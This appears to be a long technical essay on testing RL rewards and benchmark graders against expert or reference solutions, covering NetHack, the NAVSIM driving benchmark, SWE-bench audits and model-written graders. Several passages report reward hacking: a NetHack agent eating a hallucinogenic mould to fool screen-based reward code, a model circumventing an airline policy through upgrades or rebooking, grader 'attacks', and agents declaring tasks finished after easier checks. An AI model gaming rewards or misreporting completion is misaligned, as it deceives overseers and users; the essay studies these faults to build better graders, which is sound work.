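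An average success rate can hide which problems the model fails on. If the model succeeds 10% of the time on one problem in a hundred and never on the others, its average is still 0.001, but 99.2% of groups fail completely. Extra attempts would help only on the few solvable problems, so the team should count failures for each problem.

*The Halt Vector* (2026) describes a check that can be run before training, which scores saved attempts under each candidate reward and counts the problems on which all eight attempts get the same score. If all eight attempts fail and the reference solution also fails, the grader may be broken. The count is also useful during training. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) finds a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems on which every attempt fails and the model's relative performance. Some of this correlation is expected, since a weaker model fails more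 often whatever the cause.

### Is the specification or the learner at fault?

One view is that a reward no available learner can follow is badly specified, because designers write a reward to teach a behaviour and this one doesn't teach it. Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" broadly, to include the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward. On this view, the designers should change the task or the reward, for example by adding easier problems or giving partial credit.

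The other view is that the reward is already correct, because the intended behaviour earns the most. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) describes groups of attempts that all fail as *exploration stagnation*, in which the model learns only from its own attempts, so its initial ability limits what it can discover. On this view, the remedies change how the model searches. *XRPO* (2025) puts worked examples in the prompt for problems on which the model keeps scoring zero. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) adapts the idea of starting late in a demonstration. It gives the model the first part of a reference solution to complete, and adjusts the length of that part to reach a target success rate. In the final test, the model has to solve the whole problem without this help.

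Changing the learner does not always help. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested methods that score each step of an attempt by how often continuations from that step succeed. When no continuation succeeded, the steps had no useful scores. Using a different model to generate the continuations produced non-zero scores, but performance on the hard task did not improve.

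By the definitions used here, this is a learner fault, because a higher-scoring behaviour exists and the learner has not found it. The team can still change the reward, but while worked examples and partial solutions leave the ranking of behaviours unchanged, a new reward can rank a worse behaviour above a better one. Suppose the team awards 0.1 for each of ten tests passed. A program that stores the answers to nine tests earns 0.9, while an honest attempt that passes six earns 0.6. Under the pass-or-fail reward, both would have earned nothing, so training would have encouraged neither.

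Potential-based shaping avoids this risk. As in the boat race, it rewards changes in a quantity Φ that measures progress. With a discount of γ, the added reward for moving from state s to state s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). If Φ is zero whenever a run ends, the discounted added rewards over the run sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The expert and the policy start from the same state, so both returns change by the same amount and the expert gap stays the same. The team can also use this to test its code easily, because a gap that changes after shaping means that something is wrong.

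For example, a ten-step task might give a reward of 1 on completion, with no discount and Φ equal to 0.1 for each step completed so far. An agent that completes four steps and gives up gets 0.1 four times, then loses 0.4 when the run ends, for a total of 0. An agent that finishes gets 0.1 for each of the first nine steps. The tenth step ends the run, so the agent loses 0.9 and gets the reward of 1, which brings its total to 1. Both totals match the original reward, but the agent now gets feedback after every step.

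That feedback helps only a learner that gives credit to individual steps. Group-relative training often gives each attempt a single total score, and shaping leaves that total at 0 for every failure. In that case, 98.4% of the groups would still have no signal. The team would have to give credit step by step or start the model partway through a solution.

### Hand-written programs and learned agents in NetHack

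NetHack has both problems. To win, a player must descend through about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface. A player who dies starts again in a new dungeon. Winning is easy to detect, but Dharna and colleagues point out that it happens too rarely to provide a usable signal by itself. Researchers therefore usually train on the game score, which also counts things like killing monsters and collecting gold.

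A 2021 competition compared learned agents with hand-written programs at the game NetHack, ranking entrants by number of wins and then by median score. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports that no agent came close to winning the game and that hand-written programs took the top three places. The best of them, AutoAscend, had a median score of 5,300, nearly three times that of the best neural entry, which itself relied heavily on hand-written rules.

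If AutoAscend is the expert, the gap is clearly positive, so the learned agents had missed behaviour worth far more points. Hambro and colleagues attribute much of AutoAscend's advantage to its strategies, such as exploring a level, fighting or emergency healing. It could interrupt these when circumstances changed. It also had rules drawn from human knowledge of the game, such as waiting at least 500 turns between prayers when starving. A learned agent had to discover the long sequences of actions in such strategies one keystroke at a time.

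In *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023) tested some of these explanations by training networks on recordings of AutoAscend's games, labelled with the strategy it was using. Their best agent, which combined imitation with reinforcement learning, improved on the median score of earlier fully neural agents by 25%. They also found that larger networks and datasets would not be enough to match the best hand-written programs, so exploration and scale were only part of the problem.

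The gap did not show that the game score was well specified. Many high-scoring agents in the competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of heading for the amulet, and some expert human players deliberately win with as low a score as possible. Other NetHack rewards have had faults that only a better learner exposed. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that appeared to reach a character called the Oracle in 40% of its games, a task at which earlier methods had often failed. The agent had stayed on the first level and eaten a mould that causes hallucinations. This sometimes made nearby monsters look like the Oracle, and the reward code checked only what was on the screen.

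By 2026, language models could play NetHack without any training on it, but they scored much higher with the help of hand-written code. Cupiał and colleagues tested 14 models, which averaged 84 points when they chose individual keystrokes and 318 when they used a library of hand-coded skills. Even with the skills, they came nowhere near completing the game.

Singh and colleagues report much higher scores from newer models. Claude Opus 5.5 played ten games per round and revised its notes and programs after each round, while its weights stayed fixed. Its mean score rose from about 2,000 in the first three rounds to about 5,800 in the last five. The other five models they tested showed no reliable improvement.

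That figure is not comparable to AutoAscend's 5,300, although the two are close. Claude Opus 5.5 had an expert guide and always played a Valkyrie, one of the easiest characters, while AutoAscend had to play every type. About one in 20 of AutoAscend's Valkyries scored more than 30,000. A few long games can also raise a mean far above the median. In one round, three of Claude Opus 5.5's ten games earned 69% of its points. Running both agents on the same Valkyrie games would be a much fairer comparison.

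## When the reward penalises the expert: human drivers in NAVSIM

A reward made up of several rules can penalise an expert for breaking one of them, even when breaking it was sensible. This happens often in NAVSIM, a benchmark for software that plans a self-driving car's path. NAVSIM's scenes come from recordings of human drivers, so its designers could see which rules people break, and they have tried more than one way of handling these violations. Developers also train planners on NAVSIM's rules, so its score is a specified reward as well as a test.

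### How NAVSIM scores four seconds of driving

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2024), in *NAVSIM*, took their scenes from 120 hours of recorded driving. In each scene, a planner receives camera images, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, right or straight on. It then commits to a path for the next four seconds. A simulator moves a virtual car along that path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

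PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12.

*Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, by the same team, defines the five terms:

- NC (no at-fault collision) is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a static object such as a traffic cone, and 0 if it hits a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if any corner of the car leaves the drivable area, and 1 otherwise.
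- EP (ego progress) is the distance the car covers along its route, divided by an estimate of the farthest it could safely have gone.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car is ever within 0.9 seconds of hitting something at its current speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
- C (comfort) is 0 if the car accelerates or changes its acceleration too sharply, and 1 otherwise.

Because NC and DAC multiply the other terms, a car that hits a pedestrian scores zero for the scene however well it does on the rest. The benchmark averages the scores over about 12,000 test scenes and reports the result out of 100.

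In 2026, planners caught up with the human drivers and then narrowly passed them. The planner in *FPD-Drive* (2026) scores 94.9, against 94.8 for the humans. DriveZero, a planner trained without human demonstrations, has exactly the same score as the humans but earns it differently, as the breakdown in *TerraTransfer++* (2026) shows:

| | NC | DAC | TTC | C | EP | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
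| Human drivers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| DriveZero | 99.0 | 99.2 | 96.0 | 100 | 93.1 | 94.8 |

Progress accounts for almost all of the humans' lost points (5 × 12.5 / 12 = 5.2). DriveZero gains 2.3 points on the humans through progress, but loses 1.7 by driving too close to other road users and 0.7 through collisions and leaving the road. It caused a collision in between 1% and 2% of scenes, while the humans caused none. If we prefer the humans' driving, their tie with DriveZero is evidence against the reward.

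The comparison favours the humans, though. The recorded traffic already fits their movements, as in the driving logs discussed earlier. Dauner and colleagues also removed every scene in which the human scored below 0.8 out of 1. A human who fails NC or DAC scores at most 0.5, and one who fails TTC scores at most 7/12, or 0.58. The filter should therefore remove every scene in which the human fails a safety term, so the perfect safety scores follow from the selection.

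Before the filtering, human drivers averaged 90.9 on the full set of training recordings and appeared to leave the drivable area in 3% of scenes. Dauner and colleagues found that such failures often came from errors in the data. Some recorded outlines of other vehicles were wrong, and the outline used for the driver's own car was larger than the car.

The progress term raises a different problem because it depends on an estimate of how far a car could safely go. The estimate comes from PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that is given the exact position of every road user and tries several speeds. Dauner and colleagues point out that a planner can't get a full progress score just by imitating people. PDM-Closed scores only 89.1 overall, largely because it has more collisions and near misses than the humans.

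Yao, Li and colleagues, in *DriveSuprim*, show how much the score favours faster driving. They took 256 promising paths for each scene and used the score itself, with hindsight, to pick the best one. The selected paths averaged 98.7, with near-perfect safety terms and 97.1 for progress. Training on this score therefore pushes a planner to cover about 11% more ground than a human does. That may be better driving or less cautious driving. A driver who slows down near a child on the pavement loses progress points, and no other term makes up for the loss.

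### Excusing what the human also did

The designers of version 1 wanted a term for red lights but left it out because human drivers frequently appeared to run red lights when they hadn't. These errors arose because the dataset fills in missing traffic-light states automatically.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added the term in version 2, together with one for driving on the correct side of the road (DDC). Both multiply the score, like NC and DAC. The weighted average gained a term for lane keeping (LK), and two comfort terms replaced the old one. HC checks comfort using the car's recent motion, and EC checks whether successive plans are consistent. More rules gave the human more ways to fail, so Cao and colleagues also added an excuse. If the human scores zero on a term in a scene, the planner passes that term whatever it does. *Supplementary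 Materials for SafeDrive* writes the adjusted score for term m as

s̃ₘ = 1 if the human's score on m is 0, and the planner's own score on m otherwise.

The total, called EPDMS, uses the adjusted score for every term:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16,

where TLC is the traffic-light term.

Cao and colleagues give two reasons for the rule. A human's apparent violation may come from a labelling error, or it may be justified, as when a driver briefly enters the opposite lane to get round an obstacle. They also warn that the rule could hide important failures, because people do not always drive safely.

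An invented scene with a parked van shows both the benefit and the danger. The human crosses into the empty oncoming lane, passes the van and returns, which fails the driving-direction and lane-keeping terms. One planner waits behind the van and makes no progress. Another passes the van and then stays on the wrong side of the road, covering slightly more ground than the human. Suppose that progress is 0.9 for the human, 0 for the waiting planner and 1 for the wrong-way planner, and that all the other terms pass:

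| | Without the excuse | With the excuse |
|---|---|---|
| Human passes the van and returns | 0 | 0.97 |
| Planner waits behind the van | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Planner passes and stays on the wrong side | 0 | 1.00 |

Without the excuse, the reward ranks waiting above what a good driver did. The excuse corrects that error but introduces another, because the planner on the wrong side of the road now outscores the human.

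The rule also weakens the expert check. It turns every zero a human driver receives into a pass, so researchers can no longer use the human's score to detect a term that wrongly penalises people. A team that uses such a rule should also keep the human's unadjusted scores.

The official leaderboard for version 2 has no human score for comparison. It uses harder scenes and adds a second stage, in which the planner must continue from artificially rendered positions near the human's path. The leaderboard multiplies the two stages' scores, so totals are much lower. In March 2026, PDM-Closed led with 56.6, ahead of DrivoR, a camera-based planner, with 54.5.

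### What the excuse does to training

*When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the rule applies. It studies GTRS-Dense, a planner that learns to predict how each of 16,384 candidate paths would score on each term, then chooses among them. The software that produced its training labels applied the rule to whole scenes, marking all 16,384 candidates as passing a term whenever the human failed it.

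Guo and colleagues recovered the original labels by rerunning this software with the excuse switched off. The human failed at least one term in 12,576 of 103,288 training scenes, or about 12%. The human failed lane keeping in 9,982 of these scenes, traffic lights in 2,156 and driving direction in 876. Failures on the remaining two terms were rare, with 18 scenes for time to collision and 10 for collisions.

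In 11,237 scenes (10.9% of the total), some candidates had passed the term and others had failed it, so the excuse removed a distinction that the planner could have learned from. In the other 1,339 scenes, every candidate had failed, so there was no distinction to remove.

A car fails lane keeping if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for two seconds, not counting intersections. In a typical scene where the human failed, 14,391 of the 16,384 candidates failed too. At their farthest, the excused candidates were typically 6.09 metres from the centre line, compared with 1.43 metres for the humans in the same scenes. However, 82% of the excused candidates also failed at least one other safety or traffic term, so they would still lose points there.

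The missing distinctions affected what the planner learned. Guo and colleagues tested its lane-keeping predictions on new scenes by measuring how often it ranked a passing candidate above a failing one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The typical score was 0.98 in scenes where the human had kept to the lane and 0.71 in scenes where the human had not, even though the two groups had similar numbers of failing candidates.

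Even if the second group contains harder scenes, difficulty alone does not explain the drop. Guo and colleagues checked this by looking at the same planner's predictions about leaving the drivable area, a term the excuse had never changed in training. Those predictions worsened much less.

They then trained the planner for a further 300 steps, using either the published labels or the unaltered ones, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. The table shows how the planner trained on unaltered labels differed from the other, in points out of 100, with the excuse switched off for scoring:

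| | Scenes where the human failed a term | Other scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | +2.5 to +3.5 | +0.3 to +0.7 |
| Consistency of successive plans | −7.6 to −6.3 | −2.1 to −0.8 |
| Total score | −0.2 to +0.4 | −0.3 to 0.0 |

The unaltered labels improved lane keeping, mostly where the excuse had applied, but made the plans less consistent from one moment to the next. The total score showed no clear difference. Each term has a weight of only 2 out of 16, so a gain of 3 points in lane keeping adds about 0.4 to the total and a loss of 7 points in consistency subtracts about 0.9. Differences between random seeds are large enough to hide the net effect, so a team that looked only at the total would have concluded that the labels made no difference.

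The experiment doesn't show that the unaltered labels are the right ones. If the human left the lane to pass a van, a planner trained on those labels learns to stay behind the van.

### A numerical fault and a blind policy

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, tested version 2 with *blind policies*, which lack information that the task requires. A car that ignores all other traffic clearly drives worse than a person, so if it outscores the human, the reward has ranked them in the wrong order.

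Their simplest blind policy, called Ignore-All, drives straight ahead as if the road were empty. Another follows the planned route on a map but also ignores other road users. With a standard installation of the software on the computer they audited, both outscored the recorded humans:

| | Original calculation, with the excuse | Original calculation, without it | Stable calculation, with the excuse |
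|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 74.0 | 0.00 | 88.9 |
| PDM-Closed | 67.1 | 0.09 | 86.2 |
| Blind, follows the route | 79.2 | – | 45.1 |
| Blind, drives straight (Ignore-All) | 79.6 | 0.00 | 13.3 |

The cause was a numerical fault. A planned path is a list of positions, and the simulator calculates the car's speed and steering from it by solving a set of equations. With this combination of software libraries and processor, the solver could give absurd answers. In one case it returned an initial speed of −491 metres per second, when an accurate calculation gave about 12.5. In a test on 32 scenes, Ignore-All's planned paths were typically about 20 metres long, but the simulated car typically ended up 5 kilometres away.

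The human drivers' paths went through the same calculation, so the humans also appeared to leave the road in almost every scene. The rule then removed every planner's penalties for leaving the road, driving on the wrong side and failing to keep to the lane. On each of these terms, it changed Ignore-All's failures to passes in more than 99.9% of scenes.

The score still penalised collisions, but a simulated car that speeds off into the distance rarely hits anyone. Ignore-All failed the collision term in 4.9% of scenes, while the human drivers failed it in 10.7%, which helps explain why the blind policy scored higher.

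The excuse raised the human drivers' score from zero to a believable 74.0. Anyone who saw a zero would have suspected a fault.

Wei and colleagues confirmed the cause by fixing the calculation while keeping the excuse. On 450 harder scenes, solving the equations differently gave the humans 62.8 and Ignore-All 43.9. Changing the library versions instead gave the humans 98.8 and Ignore-All 12.5. The humans scored higher both times, but their score varied by 36 points, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the exact numbers.

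The audit covers one configuration, and published results rarely list the numerical libraries behind them, so nobody knows how many results were affected. Guo and colleagues found no runaway paths among the human drivers in the training scenes, so this fault did not contribute to the 10.9% of those scenes in which the excuse erased distinctions. They also found that the labels depend on the processor. When they regenerated the labels for 4,992 scenes on a newer Intel chip, none of the scenes completely matched the published labels. When they made the main numerical library use its routines for an older chip, 4,991 of them did.

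Cao and colleagues discourage researchers from reporting their own EPDMS scores on the version 1 test scenes, partly because library versions and the excuse setting can change the result. For example, *SimWAM* (2026) lists a human score of 90.3, but the individual terms beside it should combine to about 94. Guo and colleagues describe scoring software that applied the excuse to the individual terms but not to the total, which might explain the difference.

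Ignore-All's low score of 13.3 is only mildly reassuring. This blind policy leaves the road at the first bend, so its score mostly reflects the penalty for doing so. The route-following policy is a stricter test because it can stay on the road without seeing any traffic. It scored 43.8 points below the humans under the stable calculation.

The margin is much smaller in version 1. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a planner's cameras with stored information about the fixed surroundings. The planner had data on the car's own motion but none on current traffic, yet it scored 91.1. That is 3.7 points below the humans and slightly above ReCogDrive, a planner with cameras, which scored 90.8. Version 1 correctly ranks the humans above the planner without cameras, but a planner can earn most of the available points without detecting other cars.

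### Choosing a repair

When a good driver fails a term, the team should watch the scene before changing the reward. Sometimes the human did drive badly. In that case the term is correct, and the team should keep it and get a better demonstration for that scene.

If the team can identify what the term gets wrong, it should rewrite it. For example, it should correct an outline that is too large for the car or replace a numerical routine that fails. Lane keeping probably needs more than one change. In 32% of the scenes where the excuse erased a lane-keeping distinction, the human stayed within a metre of the centre line, which suggests that the half-metre limit is too strict. In another 9%, the human went more than 3.5 metres from the line, roughly the width of a lane. A slightly wider limit would not help in those scenes, but an exception for blocked lanes might.

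Guo and colleagues also tried measuring lane keeping from the human's path instead of the centre line. Under this version, 64% of the candidates that the excuse had let through failed, so it would restore many of the lost distinctions. But it also penalises a safe path that differs from the human's, which Dauner and colleagues designed NAVSIM to avoid.

Lowering a term's weight makes sense when the term is accurate but counts for too much, as comfort might when it competes with progress. It is a poor remedy for false failures. In the parked-van scene, suppose the team moves driving direction into the weighted average with a weight of 2. The human then scores 0.75 and the waiting planner 0.72, so the order is right, but by only 0.03. On an ordinary street, the same change would reduce the penalty for driving on the wrong side from the whole score to 2/18, or 0.11.

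Reweighting the terms also can't recover information they no longer contain. Wei and colleagues found no set of weights that put PDM-Closed more than 0.17 points ahead of Ignore-All once the numerical fault had triggered the excuse.

Excusing a term works best when humans rarely fail it and their reason for failing it would apply equally to the planner. Excusing only violations no larger than the human's is safer. In the lane-keeping scenes, 85% of the excused candidates had strayed farther from the centre line than the human, so they would lose the excuse. So would the planner that stays on the wrong side after passing the van. The team should also track how often the excuse applies. They should look at the scenes if the rate is 12%, while a rate near 100% almost certainly means that part of the scoring is broken.

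Leaving a term out is appropriate when the data isn't sufficient to judge it, as with the traffic lights in version 1. A team can leave it out of the whole benchmark or only the affected scenes. For a term that multiplies the score, leaving it out and marking it as passed give the same result. In a weighted average, the results differ slightly because a pass earns points. If a planner makes half the possible progress and passes everything else, it scores 0.84 when lane keeping counts as a pass and 0.82 when the team removes the term and its weight.

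The choice matters more in training. Marking every candidate as passing teaches the planner that any path in that scene keeps to the lane, while leaving the term out teaches it nothing about lane keeping there. Guo and colleagues also tested leaving the term out. Compared with the published labels, this raised lane keeping by 0.2 to 0.3 points across all test scenes, while the unaltered labels raised it by 0.8 to 1.0. Leaving the term out did not clearly make the plans less consistent. It is a sensible default for training when there are too many scenes to watch and the team can't tell why the human failed.

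Version 1 removed the whole scene when the human's score was too low. Removing the scene is reasonable if the recording is faulty, but it also discards the scores on every other term. If drivers mostly break the rules to get round obstacles, the benchmark loses its obstacle scenes, and a planner that can't get past a parked van would not lose points for it.

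## Reference solutions for coding and other language-model agents

Graders for language-model agents can go wrong in much the same ways as NAVSIM's rules. In a typical coding task, the agent gets a bug report and a copy of a project's code, and hidden tests determine whether its fix passes. The tests are the specified reward, and the policy is the language model and its *scaffold*, the software that gives it tools and instructions. The expert demonstration is a reference solution, usually a human programmer's fix for the same bug. To run the check, the team applies that fix to a fresh copy of the code, runs the tests and compares the result with the agent's.

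Getting a demonstration for a coding agent is far easier than recording a pilot or a driver, because many coding tasks already come with a reference solution. That solution should get the same score every time, so the team can check each task separately, as in Ng's speech example. Only the agent needs repeated attempts, because its answers vary.

### What a passing reference solution proves

In January 2026, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advised developers to write a reference solution for each task and make sure it passes all of the task's graders. A passing reference solution shows that the task can be solved and that the graders accept at least one correct answer. Anthropic adds that when a leading model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is usually broken.

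A hundred failures alone can't prove that a task is broken. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has only a 0.6% chance of failing 100 times in a row (0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.006), but one that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.905). Running the reference solution helps distinguish a broken task from a hard one. If the solution fails, the team has to repair the task or the grader before training on that task. If it passes, the model may be too weak. Training then has the problem described earlier, that a group of failures gives no signal.

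In *DeployBench*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked agents to set up the software behind 51 research papers on an empty machine, then tested each setup by running a small version of one of the paper's experiments. The researchers' own setup scripts passed on all 51 tasks, while the best of five models passed on 51.0% and the worst on 7.8%. Since the graders could pass a working setup, most of the failures were probably the agents' fault. In 102 of the 181 failures, the agent decided it had finished, often after checking something easier than the task required.

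A passing reference solution is weaker evidence that a task is fair when the solution's author knew things that the instructions leave out. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, has 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. Each task's tests come from the same change to the project as its reference solution, so the reference solutions all pass, even though many of the tasks are unfair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description of at least 59.4% of the audited tasks.

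In one of these tasks, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The human programmer happened to choose that name, but it doesn't appear in the bug report, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another task, the original programmer fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three, but the agent's instructions describe only one. As in the row of cells with a hidden goal, the expert gap is positive because the human programmer knew something the agent did not.

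OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions ask for one space while the hidden test expects two.

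To catch such faults, the team should have someone solve the task from the instructions alone, without seeing the tests or the original fix. That person's solution to the one-space task would fail immediately. Anthropic similarly suggests that two experts should independently agree on whether an answer passes and be able to pass the task themselves.

An agent's success doesn't prove that a task is fair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI also found that models from three companies could reproduce some reference solutions or task descriptions from memory. A team that writes new reference solutions should therefore keep them private.

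### When the grader causes the low score

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, where agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. With corrected grading and a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post by the benchmark's maintainers, reports that the new scaffold raised the score from 42% to 78% and the grading corrections then raised it to 95%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from the scaffold, which is on the policy's side, and the rest from correcting the grader.

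The scaffold's effect depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points lower with the new scaffold than with the old one. A team that wants to know whether a model can do a task should try more than one scaffold before concluding that the model can't.

A reference solution can miss grading faults like these. The maintainers had run each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range calculated from the three results. When all three were identical, the range was a single value, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Anthropic mentions an answer of 96.12 that failed because the grader expected 96.124991…. Rerunning the reference solution would have produced the expected number exactly and passed.

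The maintainers regraded eight tasks by hand and removed a ninth, whose code downloads data from an address that no longer works. The reference solution would have revealed that problem only if someone had rerun it after the address stopped working. The maintainers also point out that the best agents scored about 20% when they built the benchmark, so many of the grading errors went unnoticed. When a grader wrongly rejects good answers, the error has no visible effect until agents can produce such answers.

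Some graders penalise agents for following instructions. Anthropic reports that METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, found tasks in which agents were told to reach a stated score but passed only if they exceeded it. If the stated target is 90% accuracy and the grader requires more than 90%, an agent that stops at exactly 90% fails, while one that ignores the target and keeps going passes. A reference solution with 95% accuracy would not expose this fault, so the team needs one that does exactly what the instructions require.

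The flight-booking case mentioned earlier is harder to classify. It comes from τ²-bench, where an agent acts as an airline's customer service worker and must follow the airline's policy. A customer wants to move a flight on a basic economy ticket. The policy forbids this, so the grader counts only a refusal as correct. Claude Opus 4.5 noticed that the policy lets basic economy customers pay to upgrade to a higher class, where flights can be moved. It proposed upgrading the ticket and then moving the flight, and the grader marked this as a failure.

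In *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic calls the solution legitimate but concedes that clever ways around a constraint could count as reward hacking in other settings. The model's system card, a longer document about its testing, is more critical. It describes the outcome as one the policy was meant to prevent, and reports that the model also got around the rule by cancelling tickets and booking new ones.

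The grader scores the worse answer higher if the goal is to do what the customer wanted, but its ranking is right if the goal is to do what the airline wanted. Scoring more solutions can't settle which behaviour is intended, so the team has to decide and put its decision in the instructions. When Anthropic rewrote the policy to rule out every route to a flight change, the model stopped looking for loopholes.

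Anthropic also corrected the airline tasks for this and other faults. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored almost the same under the original grader, at 70.1% and 70%. After the corrections, they scored 87.8% and 77.4%.

### When both solutions pass

Most coding graders give 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If the reference solution and the agent's solution both pass, the expert gap is zero however different they are. This tie is a misordering if one solution is better than the other. Someone has to read the code to find out, because the scores are the same whether or not the two are equally good.

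METR's *Research Update* (2025) did this for an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its submissions and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. Four of the 15 had passed all the tests, but none of those four included adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that fixing these four would take an average of 26 minutes each, while the original programmers had needed an average of 1.3 hours for a whole task.

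This shows that the tests left out much of what the projects require. But METR's staff didn't maintain the projects, and they didn't put the human fixes through the same review, which some of those fixes might also have failed.

A follow-up by METR (2026) dealt with both problems. Four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 agent fixes and 47 human fixes without being told which were which. The projects had already merged all 47 human fixes, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR had in effect run the expert check on its own reviewers. Because they also rejected many human fixes, a rejected agent fix was not necessarily worse than a human one.

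METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. If the maintainers accepted 34% of a model's fixes, for example, its adjusted rate would be 50%. On average, the adjusted rates were 24 percentage points lower than the pass rates on the tests. Even after the adjustment, about half of the agent fixes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The maintainers rejected some fixes for their style and others because they broke other parts of the code or did not solve the original problem.

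The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 fixes. A 95% interval for the human acceptance rate runs from roughly 55% to 81%, so the adjusted rate in the example could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The agents also had a single attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and current models are much stronger.

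The maintainers also reviewed 31 agent fixes, for 27 bugs, that had failed the tests. They found only one bug for which the tests had rejected a good fix. OpenAI found unfair tests far more often, but it examined only tasks that a strong model kept failing.

If reviewers keep rejecting fixes for the same reasons, the team can turn those reasons into tests. *SWE-Gate* (Li, 2026) contains 303 tasks built from comments in real code reviews. Each task has one set of tests for whether the fix works and another for whether it meets the reviewers' requirements. Of 644 agent fixes that worked, 221 broke a requirement. Each task also comes with a good fix and one that breaks the requirements. A team can use such a pair to check its new tests, which should pass the good fix and fail the other.

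### Graders written by models

Researchers have started to let models write graders as well as solutions. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, tested how well this works. They gave a model the same instructions and environment that an agent would get and asked it to write a program that passes every valid solution and fails every invalid one. The benchmark, published in October 2026, has 222 tasks. Some involve calling software tools with the right inputs, some involve changing records such as a customer's order, and some involve fixing code. Yin and colleagues then ran each grader on solutions that its author had not seen:

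| Type of solution | Number | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solutions | 222 | Pass |
| Valid variants, with a different presentation, method or route | 1,344 | Pass |
| Ordinary errors, such as doing nothing or only part of the task | 2,629 | Fail |
| Attacks, which seek a pass without doing the task | 798 | Fail |

The tasks came from existing benchmarks, and Yin and colleagues first audited the benchmarks' graders. They ran each grader twice on every solution to see whether the verdict changed, and investigated any unexpected verdict. They also altered the graders, for example by removing a required check, to make sure that at least one solution's verdict changed. If no verdict had changed, the solutions would not have been testing that check.

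The audit removed 45 of the 267 tasks. In 35 of them, all from Terminal-Bench, the software that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes. In three SWE-bench tasks, the software misread the results, found no tests to count and awarded full marks, so an attempt that changed nothing could pass. A reference solution also passes graders this lenient, so running one does not expose the fault. In five other tasks, the answer key conflicted with the task's own rules about which inputs an agent could leave out.

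The 19 models' graders had the opposite problem. They correctly failed 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid solutions, depending on the model, but passed only 21.1% to 70.2% of valid ones. The graders from OpenAI's GPT-6-astra had the best overall result in the main comparison, correctly judging 94.6% of invalid and 67.4% of valid solutions. Resistance to attacks was a poor guide to quality. On tasks that involve changing records, GPT-5.6-sol's graders blocked every attack but accepted only 23.0% of valid solutions.

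Most of the wrong rejections came from graders that rejected every solution. In records for nine of the models, these graders accounted for 87.9% to 96.0% of the valid solutions rejected. Running the reference solution once through each of these graders would expose the fault.

A separate set of 222 graders from GPT-6-astra shows roughly how much this would help. Under each of four settings, between 68 and 75 of them rejected everything, and these produced 93.3% to 95.5% of the wrong rejections. If the tasks have similar numbers of valid solutions, the other graders wrongly rejected only about 2% to 4% of the valid solutions they graded.

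Yin and colleagues read 16 of the faulty graders to find out what had gone wrong. One, for a task about a customer who wanted to close a credit card, rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted tools left out a harmless query that the instructions allowed. Another had to count the office items in an order and did not count headphones as an office item.

The models had tested these graders before submitting them. Eight of the 16 had never passed a complete solution that the model judged correct, in some cases because the model had used up its allowed test runs. The other eight had passed one, but the model had tried only solutions that fitted its own mistaken assumption, so more tests of that kind would not have revealed the error. For example, for a bug in the web framework Django, the model wrote a grader that did not allow changes to certain files, then tested it with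 a fix that changed a different file.

A grader that rejects everything is wasteful in training but fairly harmless, because it gives no signal. A grader that rejects only some valid solutions can do more damage, because it trains the model to avoid a good method. The reference solution may well pass such a grader, so the team also needs to score other valid solutions.

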